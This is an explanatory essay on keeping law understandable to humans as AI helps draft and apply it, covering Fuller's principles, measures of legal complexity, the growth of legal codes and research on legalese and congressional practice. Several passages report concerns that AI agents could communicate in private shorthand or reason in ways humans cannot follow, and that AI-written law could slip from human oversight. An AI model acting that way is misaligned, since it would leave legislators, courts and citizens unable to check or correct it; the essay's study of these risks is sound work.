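# Keeping law legible to humans when AI systems draft and apply it

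## What it means for law to be legible to humans

The legibility of law is how well a given human reader can work out, with reasonable effort, what a law requires and how officials and courts will apply it. The idea is an old part of the rule of law, the ideal that people in power should govern through settled public rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), this ideal requires, among other things, law that people can study, figure out and use as a framework for their plans. AI systems now help write and interpret laws, and some researchers argue that this could put law beyond human understanding.

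### One rule and three readers

If a rule says nobody may drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour on a certain road, the driver knows what to do, the legislator knows what she is voting for, and a judge with a radar reading can settle a case in minutes. The legislature could instead require a "reasonable" speed, which is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a standard as opposed to a rule. The words are still easy, but the driver can no longer tell what speed will bring a fine, since that depends on how a police officer and then a court assess the rain and the traffic. The legislator still understands that she is voting to leave the question to the courts, and the judge has earlier cases to go by.

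A formula could instead set the speed limit by taking a figure from a schedule, multiplying it by a factor for the class of road, and subtracting an amount that the transport agency recalculates every few minutes from sensor data. An auditor with the agency's logs could work out exactly what the limit was at ten past four last Tuesday, but a driver on the road at that moment could not. A legislator voting for the formula would understand that limits would vary but would have little idea what they would be. An electronic sign would let the driver comply, but she would have no way to tell whether the number on it was right.

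Legibility therefore depends on the reader, and it is not the same as simplicity. Legal complexity means the features that make law hard to understand: its length, sentence structure, exceptions, required calculations, and cross-references between provisions. The sensor-driven limit is complex, but the driver also cannot predict how the "reasonable speed" rule will work, even though that rule is very simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Montesquieu associated very simple laws with despotism and thought that complicated law and fussy procedure could protect people from their rulers.

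The legislator's position is harder than the example suggests, because she often votes on only part of the law. Legislative counsel, the lawyers who turn policy instructions into bills, usually write the text of statutes, the laws that a legislature passes. Many modern statutes leave executive agencies to write the detailed binding rules, called regulations, so a legislator can read all of a traffic statute without seeing the formula that sets the speed limit.

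People now use large language models (LLMs) at several points in this process. LLMs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. The same model can draft a clause for counsel, explain it to a driver and suggest to a judge how it applies.

### Fuller's principles and the human reader

The best-known account of what rules need in order to work as law is in *The Morality of Law*, by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964). It tells the story of Rex, an inept king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Fuller derives eight principles from these failures. Rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should apply them as announced. Five of these principles bear directly on legibility, and each of the five assumes that the rules are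 addressed to a human.

The clearest example of legibility is that laws are made public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws both impose requirements on citizens and instruct officials what to do when citizens fail to comply. A secret law can still instruct officials, so there would be no need to publish laws if only officials, or the software they use, had to read them.

A rule is clear when the people subject to it can understand it. *Declaring Law* (2025), a law journal article, pairs Fuller's principles of clarity, consistency and constancy with the "maxim of manner", the conversational norm that speakers should be clear and orderly. On this view, an unclear law fails as a muddled remark does, because the people it was meant for don't understand it.

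How stable law must be depends on how quickly people can learn changes to it. Fuller objected to rules that change so often that people cannot guide their actions by them. Software could take in a new traffic code every hour, but a person who learned the code last year could not keep up. Whether compliance is possible also depends on people's attention, memory and time. A duty to check ten thousand hazards before each journey might be easy for a computer but would be absurd for a driver.

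Generality, the requirement that rules cover classes of people and conduct, helps make law legible. A general rule is short enough for a person to inspect and still covers cases that nobody has listed. If a system instead computed a separate instruction for each driver, every instruction might be perfectly clear, but no driver could learn anything from another driver's case, and no voter could judge the policy without reading the instructions one at a time.

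Fuller wrote that a total failure on any one of his principles produces "something that is not properly called a legal system at all". Part of his reasoning was that nobody could have a moral obligation to obey a rule that was secret, unintelligible or impossible to follow. Many philosophers reject the inference. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022), a set of course notes, objects that a state can have laws that nobody is morally obliged to obey, and adds that a villain directing evil henchmen would also need to follow Fuller's advice. Joseph Raz, a leading critic, compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife effective for good purposes or bad.

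The two camps can agree on most questions about legibility, since both want rules that people can follow. Their positions diverge once machines can read the rules on people's behalf. If Fuller's principles matter only because they make law effective, then a citizen whose AI assistant reads the rules and keeps her from breaking them has lost very little. But Fuller thought that law addresses each person as "a responsible agent, capable of understanding and following rules". Someone who complies because she is following her software's instructions is not acting as that sort of agent, even if the outcome is good. Neither side considered this case in the 1960s, and much of the present disagreement about AI and law depends on it.

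### The argument that law could become incomprehensible

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and those people can object or refuse. If AI takes over their work, institutions could drift away from what people want without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen in the legal system, among other places, because humans currently write, interpret and enforce the law and use their discretion in doing so.

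Kulveit and colleagues report that people already use AI to draft contracts and analyse legal documents. They call it "conceivable" that AI will come to play a significant role in drafting legislation, interpreting it and deciding cases, and they sketch two ways this could go. In the milder future, politicians still nominally decide, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Oversight bodies still exist but rely on more AI to review AI decisions. In the more extreme future, AI systems dominate drafting and interpretation and "optimize for machine-compatibility over human understanding". Citizens cannot navigate the rules without AI help, and they lose the ability to take part in the legal system as autonomous agents.

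This prediction is conditional, and Kulveit and colleagues give no example of a statute that has already gone this way. They also say little about why AI drafters would favour machine readers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a possible mechanism in a neighbouring field. When AI agents (systems that pursue tasks with little supervision) work together, they can communicate more efficiently through compressed signals and private shorthand, which are hard for people to read. The agents' own need for rules could also push law towards machine readers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) envisages coded law that software can evaluate each time an agent acts. Its design keeps the natural-language text of each provision, with its ordinary legal interpretation, beside the code, so a version for machines need not displace the version for people.

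LLMs read ordinary prose, which is a further reason to doubt that machine-compatible law would look alien on the page. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models, a document meant to guide how they behave, is in plain English, even though it names Claude as its primary audience and Claude models wrote some of the first-draft text. Machine readers remove one of the old reasons for keeping law short, so if AI drafting does make law illegible, the cause will probably be ordinary sentences so numerous and interlinked that no person could understand the whole.

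Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, ties the worry to Fuller's principles. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, considers AI agents that outperform humans at most cognitive tasks, and names four ways in which they could damage the rule of law:

- They could produce new rules so fast that people cannot know what the law is at a given time, which would destroy stability.
- They could reason in ways, or even in languages, that humans cannot follow, so that nobody could extract a clear standard from a judgment that an AI wrote.
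- They could set standards that people cannot meet, such as a duty to monitor and guard against an unfathomable number of risks.
- They could replace fixed rules with dynamic ones that adapt in real time, which would lack generality and publicity. Kolt would not count these as law at all, and describes them as an exercise of arbitrary power.

Kolt says that his account of AI's legal roles mixes description with speculation. AI already fills some of these roles. A Brazilian municipality used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some US federal judges have used it in researching and drafting opinions. Rules that adapt in real time also exist, but only in online communities whose members are AI agents. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), which came after Kolt's account, reports an experiment in which groups of agents drafted legal texts, including red lines for their own conduct. The damage to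 human legal systems remains a forecast. Kolt acknowledges in a footnote that AI might instead make law more consistent and so strengthen the rule of law.

The four harms differ in how much they depend on better AI. The harm from speed hardly depends on it, because an LLM can already produce a long bill faster than any committee could read it. Legislative votes and agency procedures keep the statute book from changing every hour, so this harm would arise if institutions relaxed those steps, even if AI did not improve. Judgments that rest on reasoning no human can follow would require courts to accept something they do not accept now, and probably also a different kind of AI system.

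Illegible law would also weaken one plan for keeping AI under control. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose designing AI systems to follow law, largely because democratic law ideally comes from transparent and publicly accountable processes. But Kolt acknowledges that the plan becomes circular if AI systems write much of the law, because AI would then help make the rules meant to steer it. One way to avoid this is to ensure that legislators and citizens can read the rules for themselves.

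### What AI would change

An obvious reply is that most people already cannot read most law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that much modern law is necessarily technical and that lay people often need professional advice. Some theorists therefore ask only that there be a competent profession to give that advice and that its members be able to form a reliable picture of the law. Someone who pays an accountant to do her taxes already lives under rules she cannot navigate alone. If she asked an LLM instead, she would be replacing one helper with a cheaper one.

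This seems largely right about ordinary citizens, so critics of AI drafting should not compare it with a past in which everyone understood the law. It is less true of legislators, judges and lawyers. Until recently every provision had a human author, so at least one person had some idea of what it was meant to do. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) distinguishes AI that supplies material to a human drafter from AI that writes the law itself. If AI writes the law itself, a clause could pass through a busy office and a party-line vote and take effect without anyone having understood it.

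People can live under laws they have not read partly because officials detect and punish only some breaches. Kolt warns that AI could make "perfect enforcement" possible, with a penalty for even the most minor infraction. An honest misreading that now goes unpunished would then bring a fine every time.

Relying on professionals to interpret the law depends on independent checking. A client who doubts her lawyer can ask another lawyer, and a judge can correct them both, because the lawyers and the judge can all read the source. If they each rely on an AI system to interpret the law, the second opinion may come from the same model as the first. AI researchers study the general form of this problem as scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI work that they could not check well unaided. Kolt discusses a version in which advanced AI systems evaluate whether other AI systems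 comply with the law, which he considers neither trivial nor free of risk.

A legibility requirement instead restricts the work so that a person can check it. It is a rule that law, or an AI system's legal output, must be understandable to specified humans before it takes effect. Kulveit and colleagues include a similar rule among their remedies. For the sensor-driven speed limit, it might bar the agency from fining anyone until it had shown that a traffic judge could work out the limit by hand from the logs within an hour.

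## How the complexity of law is measured, and how fast it is growing

Any requirement that law be understandable needs a way to check whether a text meets it. Experiments with human readers are the most direct check, but they are slow and can cover only a few passages. Most research on legal complexity instead uses measures that software can compute from the text alone, which makes it practical to measure a whole legal code, or every edition of it over a century.

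### Length, nesting and cross-references

The simplest measure is a word count. *The Impossibility of Comprehending, or Even Reading, All Federal Regulations*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, converts the count into reading time. In 1970 the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects all US federal regulations, had 35.4 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, for 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, would have needed about 14 months to finish it. By 2016 it had 104.6 million words, which would take about three and a half years.

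The main weakness of word counts as a measure of complexity is that nobody needs to read the regulations from end to end. A table of speed limits for every road in a country would be enormous, but a driver could find her own road in seconds. A rule requiring a "reasonable speed" takes up one line, but she can't tell from it exactly how fast she may drive.

Legal texts are also nested. In the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, a title contains chapters, a chapter contains sections, and a section can contain several more levels of lettered and numbered items. *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues, 2025) treats each title as a tree. The depth of a provision is the number of steps from the title down to it, and the breadth of a level is the number of units on that level. In 1994 the title on the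 presidency had an average depth of 3.14 and a maximum of 6, while the title on arbitration had an average of 2.74 and a maximum of 5.

Nesting depth matters because a clause five levels down usually applies only if the conditions above it hold, so the reader has to keep them all in mind. But drafters also add levels to make law clearer. Breaking a 100-word sentence into a numbered list adds a level, so the law scores as more complex even though most readers would probably find it easier to read.

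To study cross-references, researchers draw the law as a network in which each section is a point and each reference is an arrow from one section to another. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) builds such networks for the federal statutes and regulations of the United States and Germany. It finds that most sections receive few references or none, while a handful receive hundreds, and that this inequality grew as references multiplied. It concludes that the difficulty of navigating the law grows more slowly than the number of references suggests, because a reader who follows references keeps arriving at the same few sections.

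Reference counts also leave a lot out. The software that Coupette and colleagues used detects only references that name particular sections in a standard format. It misses references to whole chapters, references to an Act by its popular name, and defined terms, which readers may need to look up elsewhere even though nothing in the text marks them. Each reference also counts the same, whether it leads to a routine definition of "vehicle" or to an exception that reverses the rule.

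### Entropy

Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, captures how varied the words of a text are. Suppose a text uses V different words, and word k makes up a share p_k of the total. The entropy, in bits, is

S = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where the sum runs over all V words. A text that repeated a single word throughout would have an entropy of 0. A text that used all its words equally often would have the highest possible entropy, log₂ V. Dividing S by log₂ V gives normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1.

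Researchers use entropy to measure legal complexity, assuming that a text with more varied words covers more varied concepts. Entropy doesn't depend on word order, so shuffling a provision's words into nonsense wouldn't change its score. It also doesn't depend on whether readers know the words. *Lexical Complexity in US Statutes* (Hashimoto, Brown and Marshall, 2025) compared the US Code with film and television subtitles, news articles and academic articles. The Code used more sophisticated words than any of them but a less diverse range of words. Low diversity tends to lower entropy, so a statute that keeps repeating an obscure term can get a low complexity score.

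### Readability formulas

Readability formulas try to predict how hard a text is to read from surface features such as sentence length. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which was originally a tool for improving the US Navy's technical manuals:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The score estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached to understand the text, so a typical tenth-grader could understand a text that scores 10.

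Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2024), in *The Use of Readability Metrics in Legal Text*, searched 3,566 papers and found 34 that applied readability metrics to legal documents. These studies used 16 different metrics, most often Flesch-Kincaid. Of the 34, 25 were about medical consent forms and only four were about tax law. Han and colleagues found no consensus on which metric suits legal text, and most studies seemed to have picked one for convenience. There is therefore much less evidence about how these metrics perform on statutes than their popularity might suggest.

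The formula is an imperfect measure of reading difficulty. "Lien" and "tort" are short words, but many people could not define them. A cross-reference sends the reader to another provision but adds only a few short words to the sentence. Drafters often join the items of a long list with semicolons, and the formula then counts the whole list as one sentence.

### Scoring one provision

An invented provision about speeding fines shows how the scores behave. A drafter in the traditional style might write:

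> The payment by a driver of the penalty specified in a speeding notice, prior to the expiration of the period of fourteen days following the date of receipt of that notice by the driver, shall have the effect of reducing the amount of the penalty by one half.

This is one sentence of 48 words and 74 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 48 + 11.8 × (74 ÷ 48) − 15.59, or 21.3. A plain-language drafter could write the same rule like this:

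> A driver who pays within fourteen days after receiving a speeding notice owes only half the penalty.

The new version has 17 words and 28 syllables, and its grade is 10.5. The discount, the deadline and the people who qualify are the same, so the fall of almost 11 grades is due to wording alone. It came entirely from shorter sentences, since the average word became slightly longer, which raised the grade by about one.

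Entropy falls from 4.32 bits in the long version to 3.97 in the short redraft, which suggests that the redraft is simpler. But normalised entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, which suggests that the redraft is more complex. Normalised entropy rises because the long version uses "the" nine times and "of" seven times, whereas the redraft repeats only "a".

A change to the rule's substance can also improve its grade under this formula while making the rule harder to use. If the driver had to pay "soon after receiving a speeding notice", the grade would fall to 9.1, but she would no longer know her deadline. If the rule were "A driver who pays within the time in Schedule 4 owes only half the penalty", the grade would fall to 6.8, but she would have to find Schedule 4, which might contain a single number or ten pages of calculations.

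Complexity of wording is what a good redraft can remove without changing the outcome of any case. Complexity of substance is what remains, such as the number of conditions, the calculations and the exceptions, and a legislature can reduce it only by changing the policy.

### Whether the formulas detect expert redrafting

In *Validating Readability and Complexity Metrics*, Alschner (2021) applied this kind of comparison to real laws. He and his assistants collected five laws that experts had rewritten in plain language while trying to keep the content the same. The Minneapolis and New Zealand rewrites officially replaced the old texts, and the other three were unofficial.

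| Law | Words, before and after | Flesch-Kincaid grade, before and after | Normalised entropy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis City Charter | 65,554 → 12,865 | 24.9 → 12.6 | 0.81 → 0.85 |
| New Zealand commercial law bill | 35,066 → 33,523 | 29.2 → 19.8 | 0.83 → 0.82 |
| South African Equality Act, section 12 | 73 → 40 | 37.8 → 11.7 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Australian takeovers code | 31,635 → 13,764 | 47.3 → 23.5 | 0.81 → 0.84 |
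| UK Timeshare Act | 3,531 → 2,600 | 23.3 → 15.7 | 0.87 → 0.88 |

The Flesch-Kincaid grade fell in all five cases, which Alschner takes as validation of the formula. Entropy hardly changed, rising in three cases and falling in two. He suggests that entropy may track the complexity of the subject matter, which the rewrites did not change, or may be a poor measure of complexity in law. The dataset is not enough to determine which is right, because it contains no laws whose substance changed while their style stayed the same.

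*Plain Language Assessment of Statutes* (Alschner, D'Alimonte and colleagues, 2020), which studies the same five laws, is much more critical of Flesch-Kincaid and calls it a poor proxy for how well drafters follow plain-language guidance. The paper's counts of words, sentences and syllables help explain how both judgements can be right. The average sentence in the Australian code shrank from 112 words to 52, and sentences became shorter in the other four laws too, but words became longer on average in three of the five. So the formula detected the redrafting almost entirely because plain-language experts write shorter sentences. Merely replacing semicolons with full stops would have produced much of the same improvement in score.

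Other improvements barely change the score. The Timeshare Act rewrite cut legalese terms such as "offeree" from 50 to 3, but the average word became slightly longer, so the change in vocabulary did not improve the score. A grade of 47 is far above any school grade, which also suggests that the formula is being used well outside the range it was built for. I would take a large fall in the score as a sign that someone has shortened the sentences, and little more. Neither paper tested whether people understood the rewritten laws better.

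The comparison is flawed for Minneapolis because the city moved some sections of its charter into separate ordinances. Part of the 80% cut in length therefore came from moving text elsewhere, which can leave readers with as much law as before and one more place to look for it.

Measures meant to capture the substance of law can also pick up changes in wording. RegData, a project that estimates how restrictive regulations are, counts terms such as "shall", "must" and "may not". The Timeshare Act rewrite reduced the uses of "shall" and "must" from 39 to 14 without removing any obligations, because plain drafting often states a rule without either word. Alschner points out that RegData's method would record this as deregulation.

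### Greek laws that promise simplicity

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, put two features of the text into a single complexity score and applied it to 1,660 documents of Greek primary legislation from 2019 to 2025. The score is

C = min(10, max(1, 3 + 0.6h + 0.04r))

where h is the number of hedge phrases, such as "notwithstanding" and "subject to", and r is the number of references to other laws. Every law starts at 3, each hedge adds 0.6, each reference adds 0.04, and the score cannot leave the range from 1 to 10.

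Antonakaki and Ioannidis then counted how often each law used words such as "simplification", "modernisation" and "transparency". Laws that used this vocabulary clustered above the midpoint of the complexity scale, a pattern they call the "Illusion of Simplicity".

The score is a heuristic. Its weights were chosen to spread the Greek laws across the range, and the paper calls them "a calibration choice rather than a measurement". A law needs only four hedge phrases to pass the midpoint and twelve to reach the maximum. An LLM also ranked 20 much-debated laws by complexity, and the five it ranked as most complex were all in the top quarter on the formula, but no lawyers have checked either ranking.

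A more serious problem is that the formula and the tally of simplification words both use raw counts. A longer law usually contains more of everything, so the two scores could rise together even if drafters used the word "simplification" at random. Dividing both by the length of the law would show how much of the pattern remains.

The Greek result may also have an innocent explanation, part of which Antonakaki and Ioannidis give. Laws presented as simplifications often merge or amend many older ones, and they have to cite each law they change. Such a law could be very hard to read and still simplify the body of law as a whole. Researchers would have to score the whole body of law before and after the reform to find out. The Greek result is a good reason to be suspicious of the "simplification" label, but it does not show that the reforms failed.

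### How fast law is growing

Jeong and colleagues have assembled the longest series on the US Code, from 1926 to 2023. The early editions exist only as scanned pages, so the team used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct scanning errors, told it to return only the corrected text, and reviewed samples by hand. For 1994 and 2000, the word counts of the corrected scans matched those of the official digital text almost perfectly. The 1926 edition still had too many errors to analyse, so the usable series starts in 1934 and covers 48 titles.

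The total number of words rose steadily over that period, and references between titles became denser. The title on public health and welfare was small and loosely connected in the 1930s but is now the largest and one of the most connected. Data on nesting start only in 1994, because the corrected scans for earlier years lost the indentation. Since then, most titles have grown mainly by adding provisions side by side, although many titles on the economy and society have also become more deeply nested.

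Normalised entropy fell over the same decades. Jeong and colleagues read this as a sign that legal language is becoming more standardised. They may be right, but length alone could produce some of the fall. In their data, the vocabulary of a title grows on average as the number of words to the power of 0.47, so a title that doubles in length gains about 40% more distinct words. Most of the added words are rare, so they raise the denominator, log₂ V, by more than they raise the entropy in the numerator. A longer code can therefore have lower normalised entropy even if nobody changes how they draft.

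The most useful figures on growth rates come from Coupette and colleagues, who counted words, structural units (such as chapters, sections and items) and references in the same way for both countries. They counted only references from one statute section to another, or from one regulation section to another.

| Federal law | Words in 1998 | Words in 2019 | Growth in words | Growth in structural units | Growth in references |
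|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 15.2 million | 21.4 million | 41% | 63% | 40% |
| US regulations | 43.9 million | 84.3 million | 92% | 91% | 159% |
| German statutes | 5.0 million | 7.7 million | 54% | 27% | 67% |
| German regulations | 3.9 million | 5.4 million | 39% | 29% | 41% |

US statutes grew by about 1.6% a year and US regulations by about 3.2%. By 2019 the regulations were almost four times as long as the statutes, so most of the growth in US federal law was in text that legislators had not voted on. In Germany, statutes are longer than regulations and grew faster.

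US statutes had about five references per thousand words in both 1998 and 2019, because references and words grew at about the same rate. By this count, an average page of the US Code was no more entangled in 2019 than in 1998. US regulations became more entangled, going from about three references per thousand words to four. German statutes had almost 19 per thousand in 2019, but comparing the two countries is risky because German writes compounds as single words. *Rechtsbereinigungsgesetze*, for example, counts as one word where English needs something like "statutes for cleaning up the law".

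Law can shrink when a legislature sets out to shrink it. Germany passed eight of those clean-up statutes in 2006, and its counts of words, structural elements and references all fell that year for both statutes and regulations, although growth soon resumed.

European Union law also became more interconnected. *Network Analysis in the Legal Domain* (Koniaris, Anagnostopoulos and Vassiliou, 2015) mapped treaties, legislation, proposals and court decisions up to 2013 and found 998,595 links among 234,287 documents. The number of links grew faster than the number of documents.

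Newer data suggest that American federal statutes have kept growing at about the same pace. Mantzaris and Fošner (2025), in *US Code growth 1991-2025*, counted about 15 million words of permanent federal law in 1993 and over 24.4 million in the version published in 2025, an average growth of about 1.5% a year. The Code grew in 30 of the 33 years they studied.

Studies report different word counts for the United States Code. *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code* (2010) put it at over 22 million words, more than Coupette and colleagues found for 2019, and *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) put it at roughly 33 million. Much of the difference probably comes from whether studies count editorial material. Headers, historical notes and revision records make up about 54% of the words in Jeong and colleagues' data, so including them can more than double the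 count. Growth rates are therefore best calculated from counts in a single series.

The volume of new documents also doesn't measure how much law is in force. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, reports that the number of pages of proposed rules in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, fell from 19,952 to 12,920 in 2025. Agencies therefore proposed less or wrote shorter proposals, but the regulations in force did not necessarily become shorter. A proposal to repeal a rule also adds pages to the Federal Register.

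### What growth in length shows about legibility

Some growth in law may follow growth in society. *Scaling laws*, a study of US localities, found that a city with twice as many people has a municipal code only about 15% longer. Population cannot explain much of the federal growth. The US population rose by about a fifth between 1998 and 2019, which at the same rate would predict about 4% more law, but the Code grew by 41%. New technologies and new areas of policy may account for more of the difference. A long statute on a subject that had no rules before can also make people's legal position clearer than it was.

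Part of the length of legal codes comes from what Ho and colleagues call "code rot", the build-up of provisions that are obsolete, unenforceable or too tangled to work. A law still requires the Federal Reserve to report to Congress every year on a programme for $1 coins that the government stopped minting for circulation in 2011, according to The Washington Post's *America Has 3 Billion Words of Legal Code Riddled with ‘Policy Sludge’* (2026). Most readers will never come across a provision like this, so it does them no harm. An invalid provision that still looks valid is worse, because a reader can understand every word of it and still get the law wrong.

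How much the length of the law matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A driver who wants to know the discount on her fine needs only one provision and whatever it refers to. If she can find that provision, its wording and references matter far more to her than the size of the code. A legislator who wants to know whether a new bill conflicts with existing law, or a reviewer who wants a list of every offence a driver could commit, may have to search the whole code. Added length makes those questions harder to answer even if every new sentence is clear. In the 1980s the US Department of Justice tried to count all federal crimes and gave up after two years, as Ho and colleagues recount.

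## What complex law does to understanding and accountability

Psychologists have tested how well people understand law by giving readers the same legal content in different wording. This measures understanding directly, whereas word counts and readability scores only describe the text. Evidence on what happens when people don't understand the law comes from legislatures, courts and firms, where controlled comparisons are harder to find.

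### Clauses in the middle of sentences

The best-known reading experiments are by three cognitive scientists. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, began by comparing contracts with other kinds of English in a corpus of about 10 million words. Contracts had far more rare jargon, passive verbs and unusual capitals. They also had far more centre-embedded clauses, which sit in the middle of another clause and split it in two. An invented traffic rule shows the pattern:

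> A driver who receives a speeding notice (which includes any notice that the transport agency sends by post, by email or through its mobile app) must pay the penalty within fourteen days.

A drafter can untangle it by giving the definition its own sentence:

> A driver who receives a speeding notice must pay the penalty within fourteen days. A speeding notice includes any notice that the transport agency sends by post, by email or through its mobile app.

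The second version means the same and is two words longer. But in the first version 23 words separate "driver" from "must pay", and the reader has to keep the driver in mind while working through the definition. In the second version the gap is five words. The gap can be much longer in real statutes. In *Is legal jargon actually a 'magic spell'?*, Mollica (2024) cites a Massachusetts law on drunk driving that puts more than 100 words between "Whoever" and "shall be punished".

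The team then ran two experiments with 184 people. In one, according to ACSH's *Understanding Lawyers*, each participant read six short contract passages, three in legalese and three in a simpler version with the same content. People understood and remembered less of the legalese. The team's department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, reports that performance improved most when the researchers removed the centre-embedded clauses. Replacing rare words with common ones, such as "lessee" with "tenant", also helped. Passive verbs and odd capitals made no difference, although plain-language guides usually warn drafters against the passive.

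*What did I sign?*, an experiment on contracts, found that legalese reduced understanding about as much for people with more experience of written language as for everyone else, although the more experienced readers understood more overall.

Legal training helps people remember legalese, but lawyers still remember plain English better. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* describes a follow-up in which 105 US lawyers did the same kind of task. They recalled about 45% of the legalese and just over 50% of the plain versions. Non-lawyers had recalled about 38% of the legalese and 45% to 50% of the plain English, so a non-lawyer reading plain English remembered about as much as a lawyer reading legalese. Even with plain wording, both groups forgot around half of what they read.

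This is good causal evidence, because the content stayed the same while the wording changed. The size of the effect for ordinary documents is less certain. Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, objects in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that the legalese sample he examined was unusually bad. It contained "inter se", which he found in only 21 of the contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, while more than 9,000 used "hereunder". If the other samples were similarly bad, the gains from rewriting a typical contract would be smaller.

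Recall is also an imperfect measure of legibility, because a lawyer can reread a clause. Adams thinks the worst legalese consists of stock phrases whose meaning lawyers dispute, but the experiments miss these disputes because they hold meaning constant and so have to leave those phrases out.

### Why people write laws this way

The comprehension tests used contracts, but centre-embedded clauses are also common in statutes. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) found that the 2021 edition of the US Code had several times as many of them as any of six other kinds of English, including academic prose. They tested two explanations. The "copy-and-edit" hypothesis is that a drafter starts with a simple sentence, then thinks of more conditions and inserts them in the middle. The "magic spell" hypothesis is that people use a strange style to signal that a text has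 legal force, much as rhyme signals that a text is a spell.

In the first experiment, 200 American adults each wrote eight short texts about crimes such as arson and bribery. Half were laws and half were stories about someone committing the crime. For half of the texts, the researchers held back some details, then asked the writer to revise the draft to include them. In the laws, 48.1% of sentences had a centre-embedded clause, compared with 5.8% in the stories. The revised texts did not have significantly more centre-embedding than those written with all the details from the start.

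Stories are an odd comparison because they don't have to set out the conditions of an offence. A second experiment came closer to holding content constant. Researchers asked 80 people to write laws and also to explain laws to foreign visitors, as a tour guide might. The figures were 54.6% for the laws and 25.7% for the explanations. The gap shrank from about eightfold to about twofold, which is still large, but much of the first result probably came from the difference between laws and stories.

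Adams Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is* offers a simpler explanation, that when asked to write a law, people imitate the bloated legal prose they have seen all their lives. In MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style*, Gibson gives a similar explanation, that people know an implicit rule about how laws should sound. The experiments cannot separate imitation from a wish to sound authoritative. Either way, some of the convolution comes from habit, and drafters could remove it without changing what the law requires.

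The evidence against copy-and-edit is weaker than it looks because the participants revised a few sentences once, within minutes. Different people amend a real statute over decades, often by inserting words into text they did not write and may not want to disturb.

The habit has also been very stable. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity* (Martínez, 2024) analysed every law Congress passed between 1951 and 2022 and found that difficult structures remained much more common than in other English throughout the period, despite repeated campaigns for plain language. Adams thinks individual attitudes matter little, because organisations resist changing the documents they copy from.

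### Legislators who depend on their leaders

A legislator can understand badly written prose if she has enough time and a good staff. *Legislating in the Dark* (Curry, 2015) examines what happens in the US House of Representatives when members have neither. Curry, a political scientist, draws on interviews, observation from inside Congress and analysis of legislation.

He argues that control over information is one of the main sources of party leaders' power. Members vote on far more bills than they can study, so they rely on leaders and committee chairs for summaries and for cues about how to vote. The leaders and chairs who negotiated a bill know what is in it and have the staff to explain it. Leaders can deepen this dependence by holding back the text, calling the vote at short notice or packing many measures into one bill. According to the Washington Monthly's review of the book, leaders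 release long and overly complicated bills at the last minute when they want to be sure of passing them.

The 2009 financial stimulus bill is Curry's best-known example. It was more than 1,100 pages long, and Congress received the final version 13 hours before the debate began. A member would have had to read about 85 pages an hour without a break to finish before the debate. The bill passed 28 hours later.

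More time to read bills would solve only part of the problem. In LegBranch's *Is the House of Representatives Legislating In the Dark?*, Curry writes that reading a bill is "far from enough", because most members lack the technical knowledge to see what it would do. They have to ask someone, and LegBranch's *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources* reports that party leaders control a growing share of congressional staff. A leader who explains a bill can choose which parts to explain. Voters may then hold a representative responsible for a provision she never heard of, while the people who put it there go unnoticed.

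Curry's evidence shows clearly how leaders use complexity. It is much weaker on how many votes would have changed if the bills had been shorter, because Congress doesn't assign page counts and deadlines at random. The stimulus bill was a response to a financial crisis, which helps explain both its length and the hurry. Leaders may also rush bills that already divide the parties, and most members might have voted the same way after a month of study. Central control also has benefits. Curry describes a tension between deliberation and the party's ability to get things done, and thinks Congress has gone too far towards getting things done.

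### Politicians who pass laws for show

Most voters never see a bill. They can see that a politician has passed a reform, and later they may see whether it worked. *From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) presents an economic model of what politicians do when voters are slow to learn whether reforms worked. The title contrasts the orderly bureaucracy that the sociologist Max Weber described with the nightmarish one in Franz Kafka's novels.

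A simplified version with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose voters think half of all politicians are competent. Competent politicians find a worthwhile reform in 60% of their terms, and incompetent ones never do. If politicians passed only worthwhile reforms, voters would be sure that anyone who passed one was competent. They would think a politician who passed nothing had a 29% chance of being competent, since even competent politicians sometimes find no worthwhile reform.

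An incompetent politician can exploit this by passing a useless law. She loses her reputation entirely if its effects become clear before the next election, but otherwise voters take her for a skilful reformer. If she cares only about how competent she looks, she does better by passing the law whenever the chance of discovery is below 71%.

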